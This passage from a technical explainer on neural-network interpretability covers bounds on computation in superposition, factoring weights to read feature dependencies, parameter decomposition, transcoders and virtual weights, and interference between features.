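Adler and Shavit's network first averages the neurons in each channel, which weakens the interference because a false feature usually has few active neurons in its code. It then encodes the averages in new random codes and rounds the resulting neurons. The rounding restores the exact codes, so errors don't accumulate and the network can have any number of such layers.

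The network never has to hold an average for each of the m' features, so it doesn't need m' neurons for them. Averaging and encoding are both matrix multiplications with no ReLU in between, so their matrices can be multiplied in advance. The averaging matrix has a row for each feature and a column for each of the n neurons, and the encoding matrix has the reverse, so their product is a single n × n matrix.

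### Storing features and computing them

Storing features takes far fewer neurons than computing them. If at most a fixed number of features are active at once, a layer can store m' features in about log m' dimensions, and a linear readout can still recover each one approximately. This follows from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which implies that the number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space can grow exponentially with its dimension.

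Adler and Shavit prove, in the 2026 revision of their paper, that a network needs at least order √(m' log m') neurons to compute m' features. They also construct a network that computes any list of m' pairwise ANDs with order √m' log m' neurons. It has a constant number of layers, keeps its inputs and outputs in superposition, and gives exact answers when at most two inputs are active.

The formulas leave out constant factors, so they show how fast the requirements grow and not how many neurons a particular network needs. With logarithms to base 2, they give these values for a million features:

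| | Formula | Value for m' = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Storing the features | log m' | 20 |
| Computing them, lower bound | √(m' log m') | 4,500 |
| Computing them, Adler and Shavit's construction | √m' log m' | 20,000 |
| One neuron per feature | m' | 1,000,000 |

### The counting argument behind the lower bound

The lower bound comes from counting the settings of a network's parameters. If a single architecture can compute any list of ANDs when its parameters have the right values, two different lists need two different settings, because a network with the same parameters always gives the same outputs. For example, four inputs form six pairs, so there are 6 × 5 = 30 ordered lists of two different ANDs. Four bits allow only 16 settings, so the parameters must contain at least five bits.

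m' ANDs can be arranged in m' × (m' − 1) × … × 1 ways, and distinguishing these arrangements alone takes on the order of m' log m' bits, or about 18.5 million bits for a million ANDs. A layer that connects n neurons to n neurons has n² weights, so a single layer would need about 4,300 neurons to hold all this information at one bit per weight, or about 1,075 at 16 bits per weight. If the number of layers and the bits per weight stay fixed, the number of neurons must grow at least as fast as √(m' log m').

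The argument doesn't depend on how the network computes, so it also applies to networks without ReLUs. It even applies to a network that only puts m features into a chosen order, since there are m × (m − 1) × … × 1 possible orders.

If the network can make mistakes, the count is harder, because one setting could serve two lists that differ on only a few inputs. Adler and Shavit therefore count only lists that differ from each other on many inputs. The bound still holds if the network is wrong on a fixed fraction of inputs, as long as that fraction is below one half. Shi and colleagues point out that this fraction is measured only over inputs that make one of the listed ANDs true. Over all inputs with two active features, a network that always answered "false" would usually be right if the list covered few of the possible pairs.

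The bound also depends on whether the outputs must come in a fixed order. If the network may give its answers in any order and make some mistakes, the bound falls to on the order of m' bits, provided the list covers no more than half of all pairs. Adler and Shavit acknowledge that their sharpest results may therefore overstate the limits for tasks where the order of the outputs doesn't matter.

### What the bounds apply to

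The lower bound applies to an architecture that must be able to compute every list in a family. A network that computes only one list can be smaller, because its parameters don't have to specify which list to compute. Universal AND is an example, since it always computes the same list. With m = 1 million inputs, there are about 500 billion pairs, and the lower bound would give several million neurons. Universal AND needs only order √m neurons, which is 1,000 here before the factors for error and logarithms, even when its inputs are in superposition.

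Adler and Shavit also express their bound as a limit on capacity, with n neurons able to compute at most order n²/log n features. This limit is easy to overstate for a trained model, which computes a single function. If the model's features combine in a regular way, it may need fewer parameters than an arbitrary list of combinations would. The limit is more relevant if the combinations are irregular and the weights have to store each one separately. Adler and Shavit draw a similar conclusion about how far a model can be compressed, but Shi and colleagues note that this requires showing that the model's task and parameters meet the bound's assumptions.

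The construction allows only two active inputs. Allowing v of them multiplies the number of neurons by a factor of order v2ᵛ log m. With ten active inputs, v2ᵛ is 10,240, so for a million features the formula gives far more neurons than one per feature. Some of the sparse autoencoders that Borobia and colleagues examined, made for the small language model Pythia-160m, use even more active features, 64 at a time.

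Some limit on activity is probably unavoidable, at least for a single layer. Adler and Shavit note that if one layer could compute arbitrary lists of ANDs without such a limit, even with slightly fewer neurons than features, the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture would be false. The conjecture is an unproven assumption about how quickly an algorithm can find two lists of zeros and ones that have no 1 in the same position.

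### Why do the published capacities differ?

Hänni and colleagues' design for multi-layer circuits handles on the order of n^(3/2) features with n neurons per layer. Adler and Shavit's construction handles on the order of n²/log² n, close to their upper limit of n²/log n. Two papers from 2026 give different explanations for the gap.

Borobia and colleagues attribute it to what each design passes from one layer to the next. Hänni and colleagues' layers pass on approximate values. When there are many more features than neurons, the error of a linear readout can't be much smaller than 1/√n. The correction layer can handle errors of up to about n^(1/4)/√F for F features, again ignoring logarithmic factors. These two expressions are equal when F = n^(3/2), so the design is limited to about that many features. With 10,000 neurons, for example, the unavoidable error is about 0.01. The correction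 layer can handle that much error with a million features, but only 0.005 with four million. Adler and Shavit's network isn't subject to this limit because it restores exact values after each stage.

Shi and colleagues argue that the exactness of the readout can't explain the differences by itself, because a linear readout with an error below 1/2 also gives exact answers after a threshold at 1/2. They point instead to differences in the tasks, such as whether the list of ANDs is fixed, how many layers the network may use, and whether it must be correct on every allowed input. Universal AND supports their view. Its readout is approximate, but with superposed inputs, n neurons can compute on the order of n⁴ ANDs, far more than n², ignoring error and logarithmic factors.

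Both explanations hold, but for different comparisons. A threshold on the final readout doesn't help the next layer, which receives the activations before anyone applies the threshold. Borobia and colleagues' calculation therefore explains why Hänni and colleagues' chain of layers stops at n^(3/2), but not why universal AND can provide so many more features. Borobia and colleagues describe n^(3/2) as the range in which the published design is known to work, and don't rule out better designs. Hänni and colleagues informally estimate, but haven't proved, that roughly n² features may be possible, which would close most of the gap.

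## Can dependencies be read from the weights when features share neurons?

Even when features share neurons, the dependencies between them can be read from the weights, but only by someone who knows how each layer spreads its features over its neurons. Without that knowledge, the car detector in the poodle and terrier example looked like a detector of two dogs. A trained network doesn't come with this information, and Adler and colleagues propose extracting it from the weight matrices one layer at a time. Their procedure works for the first layer of small networks, but they have no algorithm for later layers. A separate line of work, parameter decomposition, splits weight matrices into many simple parts, and researchers have applied it to a small language model.

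### Two matrices inside one

Suppose layer i has nᵢ neurons and computes mᵢ features. Its weight matrix Wᵢ connects neurons to neurons, so it has nᵢ rows and nᵢ₋₁ columns. Adler and colleagues suggest that a trained Wᵢ is approximately the product of two matrices that the network never stores separately:

Wᵢ ≈ CᵢDᵢ

| Matrix | Size | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dᵢ | mᵢ₋₁ × nᵢ₋₁ | activations of layer i − 1 | a separate value for each feature of layer i − 1 |
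| Cᵢ | nᵢ × mᵢ₋₁ | these separate values | weighted sums for the neurons of layer i |

Dᵢ undoes the sharing of neurons. Cᵢ then sends each earlier feature to the feature channel codes of all the new features that use it, and the bias and ReLU compute the new features on those neurons. A transcoder, which is trained separately to replace an MLP layer, has a similar pair of matrices, but Cᵢ and Dᵢ are supposed to be factors of the original weights.

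With 1,000 neurons per layer and 5,000 features, Dᵢ is 5,000 × 1,000 and Cᵢ is 1,000 × 5,000, but their product Wᵢ is 1,000 × 1,000, so its size does not reveal the features in between. Adler and Shavit's construction merged two such matrices by design. The newer proposal is that training also produces such products, and that we can recover the two factors from them.

The factors would give us the dependency matrix. Cᵢ leads from the mᵢ₋₁ earlier features to the neurons of layer i, and the next layer's decoder, Dᵢ₊₁, leads from those neurons to the mᵢ new features. The dependency matrix of layer i is therefore approximately

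Dᵢ₊₁Cᵢ, with size mᵢ × mᵢ₋₁.

For layer 1 this is D₂C₁, as in Adler and colleagues' own example. (Their general formula, DᵢCᵢ₋₁, gives the matrix for layer i − 1.)

Take the layer from the previous section that computes x₃ AND x₆ on neurons 4 and 10. The row of D₂ for this feature averages the two neurons, so it has ½ in columns 4 and 10. The column of C₁ for x₃ has 1 in rows 4 and 10. Multiplying them gives ½ + ½ = 1. If the other two ANDs also have two neurons each and share only neuron 2, the full product is:

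| | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₆ | x₇ | x₉ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **x₃ AND x₆** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **x₂ AND x₄** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| **x₇ AND x₉** | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The 1s mark the true dependencies, and the 0.5s are interference from the shared neuron. A cut-off at 0.75 would remove the interference here, but larger layers with many overlaps may not have such a clear gap between the two.

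The product is approximate because it leaves out the biases and ReLUs. It would be the same if the layer computed ORs instead of ANDs. It can also exaggerate interference. For example, the table has ½ for the effect of x₂ on x₇ AND x₉, but x₂ alone only brings neuron 2 up to its threshold, so the neuron outputs 0 and the readout doesn't change.

### Undoing a known embedding

The first layer is the easy case. Many networks begin by multiplying the input features x by an embedding matrix C₀, with n₀ rows and m₀ columns, which mixes them into a vector. The first layer's pre-activations are then W₁C₀x + b₁. No ReLU separates the two matrices, so W₁C₀ gives the exact effect of every input feature on every neuron's pre-activation. In terms of the proposed factors, D₁ should undo the embedding, which means that D₁C₀ is close to the identity matrix (the matrix that changes nothing). It follows that

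W₁C₀ ≈ C₁D₁C₀ ≈ C₁.

The French and dog features from the first section show why this helps. Their directions are (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the first coordinate of the embedded vector is French + dog and the second is French − dog. A neuron with weights (1, 0) and a bias of −1 computes "French AND dog", but from its weights we can tell only that it ignores the second coordinate. Multiplying them by the embedding gives (1, 1), the weights of an AND on the two features.

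Adler and colleagues tried this on networks with one hidden layer, trained on an OR of eight ANDs over sixteen variables, each used once. They embedded the variables with the identity, a Hadamard matrix (made of 1s and −1s, with perpendicular columns) and a symmetric random matrix. With the identity, the codes were visible directly in W₁. With the other two, W₁ looked random, but W₁C₀ again had the expected pattern. Neurons that push the answer towards "true" had positive weights from both inputs of an AND, and neurons that push it towards "false" had a positive weight from one input and a negative weight from the other.

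In the Hadamard network, the largest raw weights of neuron 3 were in columns 2 and 15, which would suggest that these columns matter most to it. After the multiplication, Adler and colleagues could see that the neuron belongs to the code for x₀ AND x₉, among others. Pruning the network by raw weight size would therefore have selected weights based on the embedding as much as on the computation.

This is good evidence that gradient descent can learn the same kind of code behind different embeddings. But Hadamard and symmetric matrices are square, so these embeddings only mixed sixteen variables in sixteen dimensions. If an embedding had more features than dimensions, W₁C₀ would still give their exact effects on the pre-activations, but a single matrix D₁ could no longer separate them all.

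### Where the ReLU gets in the way

Adler and colleagues would like to repeat this step through the whole network, a procedure they call cascading disentanglement:

1. Multiply W₁ by the known embedding C₀ to get C₁.
2. Work out from C₁ which features layer 1 computes, and which neurons each of them activates after the bias and ReLU.
3. Write these activation patterns as the columns of a matrix, E₁, and multiply W₂ by it to get C₂.
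4. Use C₂ in the same way to find the features of layer 2, and continue to the last layer.

E₁ has the same role for layer 2 as C₀ has for layer 1. In the poodle example, its columns would be (1, 0) for a poodle, (0, 1) for a terrier and (1, 1) for a car. Multiplying the later neuron's weights by these columns gives the effects we worked out earlier, 1 for each dog and 2 for a car.

The second step is the difficult one. Multiplying W₂ by C₁ can't replace it, because C₁ describes how the old features reach the neurons, while layer 2 reads new features that exist only after the ReLU. The product W₂C₁ has a column for each of the m₀ input features, but C₂ must have one for each of the m₁ new features. Inverting C₁ doesn't work either. A neuron that computes x₁ AND x₂ outputs 0 when only x₁ is on, when only x₂ is on, and when neither is, so no later matrix can recover the two inputs from its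 output.

Someone could do the second step by eye for the network with eight ANDs, because its codes are visible and the formula is known. A large network has an unknown number of features, uneven weights and functions that nobody has listed. Mistakes would also carry over, since a missing feature in one layer leaves a missing column in the next. Adler and colleagues admit that they have an algorithmic framework and some early heuristics, but no solution algorithm. They compare themselves to Diffie and Hellman, who proposed public-key cryptography before the RSA algorithm existed to implement it.

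They also suggest using the decoder matrix of a sparse autoencoder as E₁, since it has one column for each direction in the autoencoder's dictionary. Researchers could then analyse any layer without working through all the earlier ones. But the features would again come from a separately trained network, which the combinatorial approach was meant to avoid.

### Many factorisations of the same weights

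Even a perfect fit between CD and W would not identify the features. Let M be any invertible m × m matrix, where m is the number of features. Then

(CM)(M⁻¹D) = C(MM⁻¹)D = CD = W.

The new pair gives exactly the same weights, so the network behaves identically. If M only reorders the features or changes their units, the difference is harmless. Any other M mixes features. With two features, cat and car, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) replaces them with half their sum and half their difference, and the dependency matrix then describes these mixtures instead of cat and car.

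The two readings of the later neuron in the poodle example also correspond to two factorisations. For "poodle AND terrier", D is the identity and C is (1, 1). For "car", D adds the two activations and C is 1. Both products equal the actual weights (1, 1).

Every weight matrix also has trivial factorisations. If D is the identity and C = W, each earlier neuron is a feature. If C is the identity and D = W, each new neuron's weighted sum is a feature. In superposition, there are more features than neurons, so D has more rows than columns. Some nonzero matrices N then satisfy ND = 0, and C + N fits as well as C. We therefore learn little about a network from W ≈ CD unless we restrict what C and D may be. Adler and colleagues' demonstration is convincing because the recovered codes match a formula they had chosen in advance, not because the matrices multiply correctly.

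### What could select one

Knowing the features' activation patterns is mostly enough to read dependencies from the weights. Multiplying W by those patterns gives the weight of each feature, as it did with C₀. If the patterns come from a sparse autoencoder, the result is only as reliable as the autoencoder's dictionary.

If we don't know the features, we could look for a sparse C, in which each earlier feature reaches only a few neurons. Mixing features usually fills in the zeros, which is why W₁ looked random in the Hadamard network and W₁C₀ did not. But sparsity in C is not enough, because in the trivial factorisation C is the identity, which has only one nonzero entry per column. We could also require the feature values to be mostly zero on real inputs. That rules out many mixtures, but it requires data, because we can't tell from the weights alone which inputs are common.

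Singular value decomposition, a standard method in linear algebra, splits a matrix into a sum of rank-one matrices, each of which responds to one input direction and produces one output direction. It requires the input directions to be perpendicular to each other, and likewise the output directions, which makes the answer nearly unique. But Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues point out in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) that it can't find more parts than the matrix's rank, which is at most its smaller dimension. If a layer stores five features in two dimensions, the method would split it into two parts, neither of which could correspond to a single feature.

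Using a matrix for D assumes that features can be read through weighted sums alone. Shi and colleagues describe two features that share a single dimension. Any weighted sum leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, so even the best possible D would read them poorly. A readout with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly if they are rarely active. For example, if the first feature is stored as a positive number and the second as a negative one, a ReLU can keep either sign and drop the other.

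### Splitting weights by what each input needs

Parameter decomposition adds the assumption that a network uses only a few of its mechanisms on any one input. Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. Storing this fact may involve many neurons in several layers, but removing it should not change the network's output on inputs unrelated to the sky.

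Braun and colleagues' method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, trains components that each contain a value for every weight in the network. The training has three goals. The components must add up to the original weights, a property they call faithfulness, which is stricter than matching the network's behaviour. As few components as possible should be needed on each input. Each component should also be simple, meaning its matrices have low rank and it spans few layers.

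For the second goal, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It then adds up only the k most influential components, runs the network with those weights, and trains the components to reproduce the original output. A penalty encourages the active components to have low rank.

Braun and colleagues tested it on Elhage and colleagues' network that stores five features in two dimensions. Each column of its weight matrix holds the direction of one feature, so the natural answer is five matrices with one column each. The method found them, with directions almost exactly right but lengths about 11% too short. Training was brittle, and the researchers had to adjust the method for this small case. In another network, which approximates 100 functions of the form x + ReLU(x) with 50 neurons, it found a component for each function, although some also contained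 part of a second. (Researchers dispute whether this network really computes in superposition.)

The method has two practical weaknesses. Every component is as large as the whole network, and the result depends heavily on k, which nobody knows in advance for a real model. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed both. They split each matrix into rank-one parts,

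W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … = UVᵀ,

where part c reads the direction v_c and writes the direction u_c. The number of parts can exceed the rank of W, which allows for superposition. This has the same form as CD, with U in place of C and Vᵀ in place of D, so all the freedom described above is still there. The training objective has to choose among the possibilities.

Bushnaq and colleagues train small networks to predict each part's causal importance on each input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary), instead of picking the top k. During training they multiply each part by a random number between its importance and 1, and require the output to stay the same. A part with importance 0 can therefore be fully on, fully off or anywhere in between. A penalty pushes the importances down, so a part keeps a high importance only if the output changes without it.

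On the network with five features in two dimensions, the stochastic method recovered the directions to three decimal places and the lengths to within about 1%. With an identity matrix inserted between the network's two steps, it found five parts for the features and two for the identity, while the attribution-based method failed. The stochastic method also handled a version of the 100-function task with 102 functions and 51 neurons spread over three layers.

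The two methods gave different results for the one-layer network with 100 functions. Both split its input weights into 100 parts, one per function. The attribution-based method also split the output weights into 100 parts, while the stochastic method found 50 parts that are active together on almost every input and so amount to a single part. Bushnaq and colleagues had been unsure beforehand which result to expect. They think the attribution-based method split the output weights because of a bad choice of k. Their stochastic method also split them into roughly one part per function when the importance penalty was too high, but they could recognize that mistake from the higher reconstruction error. If the correct decomposition of a 50-neuron layer is not obvious in advance, researchers will have much less to check a language model's decomposition against.

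### A language model in 10,000 parts

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter version to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. In addition to random removals, their adversarial parameter decomposition searches for the combination of removals that damages the output most, and trains the parts to withstand it. This matters when two parts cancel each other on some input. Removing either one alone would change the output, but removing both would not, so a method that tests only joint removal could misclassify them as unimportant.

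The researchers allowed 38,912 rank-one parts for 24 weight matrices. About 10,000 were used, with an average of 205 needed at each token. In separate runs with between half and four times as many parts available, the number used stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 by a stricter count. The transcoders they trained for comparison used more features whenever more were available. A stable count means the number of parts doesn't have to be chosen arbitrarily, but it doesn't prove that the parts are the right ones.

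The decomposition still loses a good deal of the model's performance. The original model has a prediction error (cross-entropy loss) of 2.71. The loss is 2.72 with all the parts switched on, but it rises to 2.99 when each part is weighted by its importance, a loss the original model had reached after about 9% of its training. The parts also withstand only a limited search for harmful removals. The KL divergence between the original output probabilities and those after removal is 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160. So the property that should select the decomposition, that unimportant parts can be removed in any combination, holds only roughly. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable.

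The result for one prompt depends heavily on this test. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers searched for the fewest parts that still predict "her" and found six, which raise the probability to 0.895. Four of them carry information about "princess" to the next token, and the other two respond to "lost". When the researchers let the search switch the parts it had treated as unimportant partly back on, the probability fell below 0.0005. A graph trained to withstand such changes needed 150 parts and kept the probability at 0.443. The six parts are enough to produce the answer, but they leave out most of what the model does to reach it, including suppressing other answers.

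In attention layers, the parts give partial information about dependencies that hold for all inputs. A head computes how strongly one token attends to another by multiplying their vectors by two matrices, W_Q and W_K, and taking the dot product of the results. There is no ReLU between the matrices, so the dot product of the directions that two parts write gives the strength of their interaction, after a correction for the distance between the tokens. The calculation uses data only to find the typical sign of each part's activation.

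In the second attention layer, W_Q has 15 parts in use and W_K has 48. One W_Q part and one W_K part interact strongly at short distances in several heads, which suggests that the pair directs attention to recent tokens. The researchers confirmed this by removing the W_Q part, which sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, whereas removing others had little effect. They found this dependency in the weights, and would have missed it if they had looked at one head at a time.

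The MLP layers have a nonlinear function between their matrices, which creates the same obstacle as before. Bushnaq and colleagues measure the connections in their graphs with gradients, which apply only to the current prompt and reduce each nonlinear interaction to a single number. They have begun to study how the parts interact across inputs, but their results are preliminary. The method therefore gets its nodes from the weights but still computes most of its edges separately for each prompt.

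The read and write directions allow some control. The researchers took a part that responds to the beginnings of emoticons, such as a colon, and replaced the direction it writes with the one for the letter "o". The edited model then completed emoticons as surprised faces. A conventional fine-tuning method trained on 947 examples produced the same change with fewer side effects, so the edit is more useful as evidence of what the part does than as a practical method.

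It is unclear whether any of this carries over to larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which proposes a rival method, states that adversarial decomposition works only on the four-layer model, and that the parts it produces in larger models are uninterpretable and respond poorly to editing.

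## How do substitute layers make feature dependencies readable?

A substitute layer makes dependencies readable by giving each feature its own neuron. Researchers train it to imitate one of a model's MLP layers, then read the connections between features from the substitute's weights instead of the model's. This has worked on much larger models than parameter decomposition has. But the substitute never matches the original exactly, and many of its connections make no difference to the model's output.

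### Sparse autoencoders leave the MLP in the way

A sparse autoencoder finds features in a layer's activations x. As Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, describe it, an encoder first computes a list s of feature activations, and a decoder then tries to rebuild x from them:

s = φ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec s + b_dec

Here φ is a nonlinear function such as the ReLU, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x̂. It also penalizes the sum of the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero. Some versions keep only the k largest activations and need no penalty.

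For the French and dog features from the first section, the columns of W_dec would be (1, 1) and (1, −1). If French has the value 2 and dog the value 1, the layer's activations are (3, 1), and the encoder should recover 2 and 1. Real dictionaries have many more features than the layer has dimensions. Farnik and colleagues use 32 or 64 times as many.

The autoencoder shows which features are present, but not how the model computed them. If we train one autoencoder on the input of an MLP and another on its output, we still have to go through the MLP's neurons to find out how an earlier feature affects a later one. For example, suppose the later feature equals the output of one neuron, ReLU(z₁ + z₂ − 1), where z₁ and z₂ are earlier features. Raising z₁ from 0 to 1 raises the later feature by 1 if z₂ is 1, but has no effect if z₂ is 0, so no single number describes the connection from z₁. A typical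 autoencoder feature involves a great many such neurons.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, express the problem with the usual formula for attribution. The contribution of a feature with activation z to a later feature z′ is

z × ∂z′/∂z,

where the second factor is the slope, the change in z′ for a small change in z. Both factors depend on the input. Dunefsky and colleagues imagine a researcher who finds that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature on one text. The researcher still doesn't know whether English surnames would activate it too, or whether Polish surnames sometimes fail to. Averaging over many texts gives a general figure, but it no longer tells us how important the connection is on any particular text.

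### Transcoders

A transcoder replaces the MLP between the features. Its equations have the same form as those of the autoencoder:

z(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z(x) + b_dec

The difference is in the training target. The input x is what the MLP receives, and the transcoder has to reproduce what the MLP outputs, so the loss is

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z(x)‖₁.

The first term is the squared error of the output. Dunefsky and colleagues call it the faithfulness loss, where faithfulness means matching the layer's outputs, not its internal steps. The second term is the sum of the feature activations, and λ sets how much accuracy to give up for fewer active features.

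Each feature reads from the residual stream along its encoder vector (its row of W_enc) and writes back along its decoder vector (its column of W_dec). The layer is still nonlinear, but each feature has a single ReLU of its own instead of sharing thousands of neurons with other features.

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models with 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. At the same level of sparsity, replacing an MLP with its transcoder raised the model's prediction error no more than inserting a sparse autoencoder did. They also examined 50 random features of each kind from one layer without knowing which method had produced them. They could interpret 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features, a difference too small to favour either method.

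### Deriving the virtual weight

The gain comes when two layers both have transcoders. Let feature i in the earlier layer have activation aᵢ and decoder vector dᵢ, and let feature j in the later layer have encoder vector eⱼ and bias bⱼ. Since every layer adds its output to the residual stream, the later layer receives

x = Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ + r,

where r is everything else in the stream. The pre-activation of feature j is therefore

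eⱼ · x + bⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢ(dᵢ · eⱼ) + eⱼ · r + bⱼ.

The contribution of feature i is its activation times the dot product dᵢ · eⱼ. The activation changes with the input, but the dot product, called the virtual weight, is the same for all inputs.

Suppose the residual stream has three dimensions, and a later feature for biographies reads (0.5, −0.5, 1) with a bias of −0.3. An earlier feature for surnames writes (2, 1, 0), and one for recipes writes (0, 2, 0.5). The virtual weights are

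- surnames: 2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 1 = 0.5
- recipes: 0 × 0.5 + 2 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × 1 = −0.5

If nothing else in the stream matters, three texts give:

| Surnames | Recipes | Contributions | Pre-activation | Biography feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1.5 and 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.5 and −1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 and −1 | −0.8 | 0 |

The contributions differ in every row, but the virtual weights are always 0.5 and −0.5. The matrix product of the later layer's W_enc and the earlier layer's W_dec gives the virtual weights for all pairs of features. This is the product Dᵢ₊₁Cᵢ from the previous section, except that both factors now come from training a substitute instead of factoring the original weights.

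The same calculation works for tokens. Multiplying a feature's encoder vector by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary shows how strongly each token directly activates the feature. For one feature in the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". Without looking at any text, Dunefsky and colleagues concluded that the feature responds to European surnames, mostly Polish ones.

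Features can also influence each other through attention. If a head moves information from token s to token t, its contribution to feature j at t is the attention score between the two tokens times the dot product of the vector at s with a direction fixed by the head's weights. The attention score, however, depends on the prompt. *Circuit Tracing* treats the attention scores on a given prompt as constants, along with the scaling factors that normalize the residual stream. This makes the connections between features linear, but the analysis does not explain why the model attended to one token and not another.

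### Features that write to several layers

In a model with many layers, ordinary transcoders tend to produce long chains of similar features that activate each other. *Circuit Tracing* describes a path of seven features that all represent Copenhagen, on a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for Copenhagen's counterpart. A cross-layer transcoder avoids such chains by letting each feature write to its own layer and every later one.

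A feature in layer ℓ reads the residual stream there, as before:

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise returns 0. The substitute for the output of the MLP in layer ℓ adds up what the features of that layer and all earlier layers write to it:

ŷ^ℓ = W_dec^(1→ℓ) a¹ + W_dec^(2→ℓ) a² + … + W_dec^(ℓ→ℓ) a^ℓ

Training minimizes the sum of all layers' squared errors and a sparsity penalty, which for each feature is λ tanh(c‖W_dec‖a). Because tanh levels off at 1, making an already strong feature stronger barely increases the penalty. The penalty therefore mainly limits the number of active features.

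To compute the virtual weight, we add up the vectors that the earlier feature writes before the later feature reads, and take the dot product of the sum with the later feature's encoder vector. Suppose a feature in layer 2 writes (1, 0) to layer 2, (0.5, 1) to layer 3 and (0, −1) to layer 4, and a feature in layer 4 has the encoder vector (1, 0.5). The first two vectors add up to (1.5, 1), so the virtual weight is 1.5 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2. We leave out the third vector because the model adds it to the stream only after the layer-4 feature has read its input.

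This design shortened the average path from input to output on the Copenhagen prompt from 3.7 steps to 2.3. The shorter path is easier to follow, but the original model may compute the answer through the longer one.

Anthropic's researchers trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with an average of 88 features active per token. The largest for Haiku had an error of about 21.7%, with an average of 235 active. Errors in early layers also affect later ones. When the transcoder replaced all MLPs of the 18-layer model, its most likely next token matched the original's on only half of the test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.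 To study a single prompt, the researchers add the missing error back at each layer, so the output matches exactly, but only for that prompt.

### Large weights between features that never meet

Virtual weights can be misleading when read as a dependency matrix that holds for every input. When Anthropic's researchers listed the largest virtual weights of a feature that prepares the model to name a game, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games.

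The cause is interference. Millions of features share a residual stream with perhaps a few thousand dimensions, so nearly every pair has a nonzero dot product. In a stream of 1,000 dimensions, two random directions of length 1 typically have a dot product of about 0.03 in size. With ten million such features, each would still have a few virtual weights above 0.16 by chance, and those would appear at the top of any list sorted by size.

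A weight between two features has an effect only when both are active together, which may never happen. Suppose an Arabic feature has a large positive weight to a feature for French word endings. On Arabic text, it raises the French feature's pre-activation, but other contributions keep the total below the threshold, so the French feature stays at 0. On French text, the Arabic feature is 0 and contributes nothing.

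Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, reproduced this effect in networks small enough to know what the weights ought to be. They returned to the networks of Elhage and colleagues, which compress a list of features x into fewer dimensions and then try to restore it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The entries of WᵀW are virtual weights between the input features and the restored ones. Ideally, each feature would connect only to itself, with a weight of 1. In the pentagon of the first section, each feature also has a weight of about −0.81 to each of the two features that are not its neighbours. This weight is nearly as large in magnitude as the correct one, but it arises only because five features share two dimensions.

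The researchers trained two copies of a network with 100 features in 20 dimensions, each from a different random start. The weights from each feature to itself were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference in one was unrelated to that in the other. Comparing two trained models could therefore help identify interference, but only if the same features can be matched between them.

Ignoring small weights doesn't solve the problem in general. Olah and colleagues also trained a network with 128 features in 16 dimensions to approximate ReLU(Ax + v), where A connects some features to others. In this network, the useful weights and the interference weights covered the same range of sizes.

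Two definitions of interference have been proposed. The first compares each observed weight with the ideal weight the network would have if its features didn't have to share dimensions. The second counts a weight as interference if removing it does not increase the network's loss. Both require far too much computation for large models. Ten million features have 100 trillion ordered pairs, and the second definition requires a separate test for each pair.

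The researchers ask readers to treat these results like preliminary remarks at a lab meeting. They are also unsure whether interference weights can safely be ignored. These weights exist in the model, and one hypothesis is that they help explain adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a network give wrong answers.

### Corrections based on which features occur together

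A cheaper correction multiplies each virtual weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together. *Circuit Tracing* uses two versions. The expected residual attribution (ERA) of source feature i on target feature j is

ERA = Vᵢⱼ × average of aᵢ, counted as 0 wherever aⱼ is 0,

where Vᵢⱼ is the virtual weight. The target-weighted version (TWERA) gives more importance to inputs on which the target is strongly active, because weak activations are often polysemantic:

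TWERA = Vᵢⱼ × average(aᵢaⱼ) / average(aⱼ).

Take two source features, A with a virtual weight of 2 and B with a virtual weight of 0.5, and four tokens:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **Target** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

A is never active together with the target, so both of its scores are 0 despite its larger weight. For B, the ERA is 0.5 × (2 + 2)/4 = 0.5. The average product of B and the target is (2 + 6)/4 = 2 and the average target activation is 1, so the TWERA is 0.5 × 2/1 = 1.

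For the game feature, sorting by TWERA removed many unrelated connections and kept sensible ones, such as the connection with a feature for ultimate frisbee. In the toy networks, Olah and colleagues compared such scores with each weight's actual effect on the loss. The scores looked much more useful when the researchers measured the share of the total benefit that the selected weights provided, rather than the number of useful weights found.

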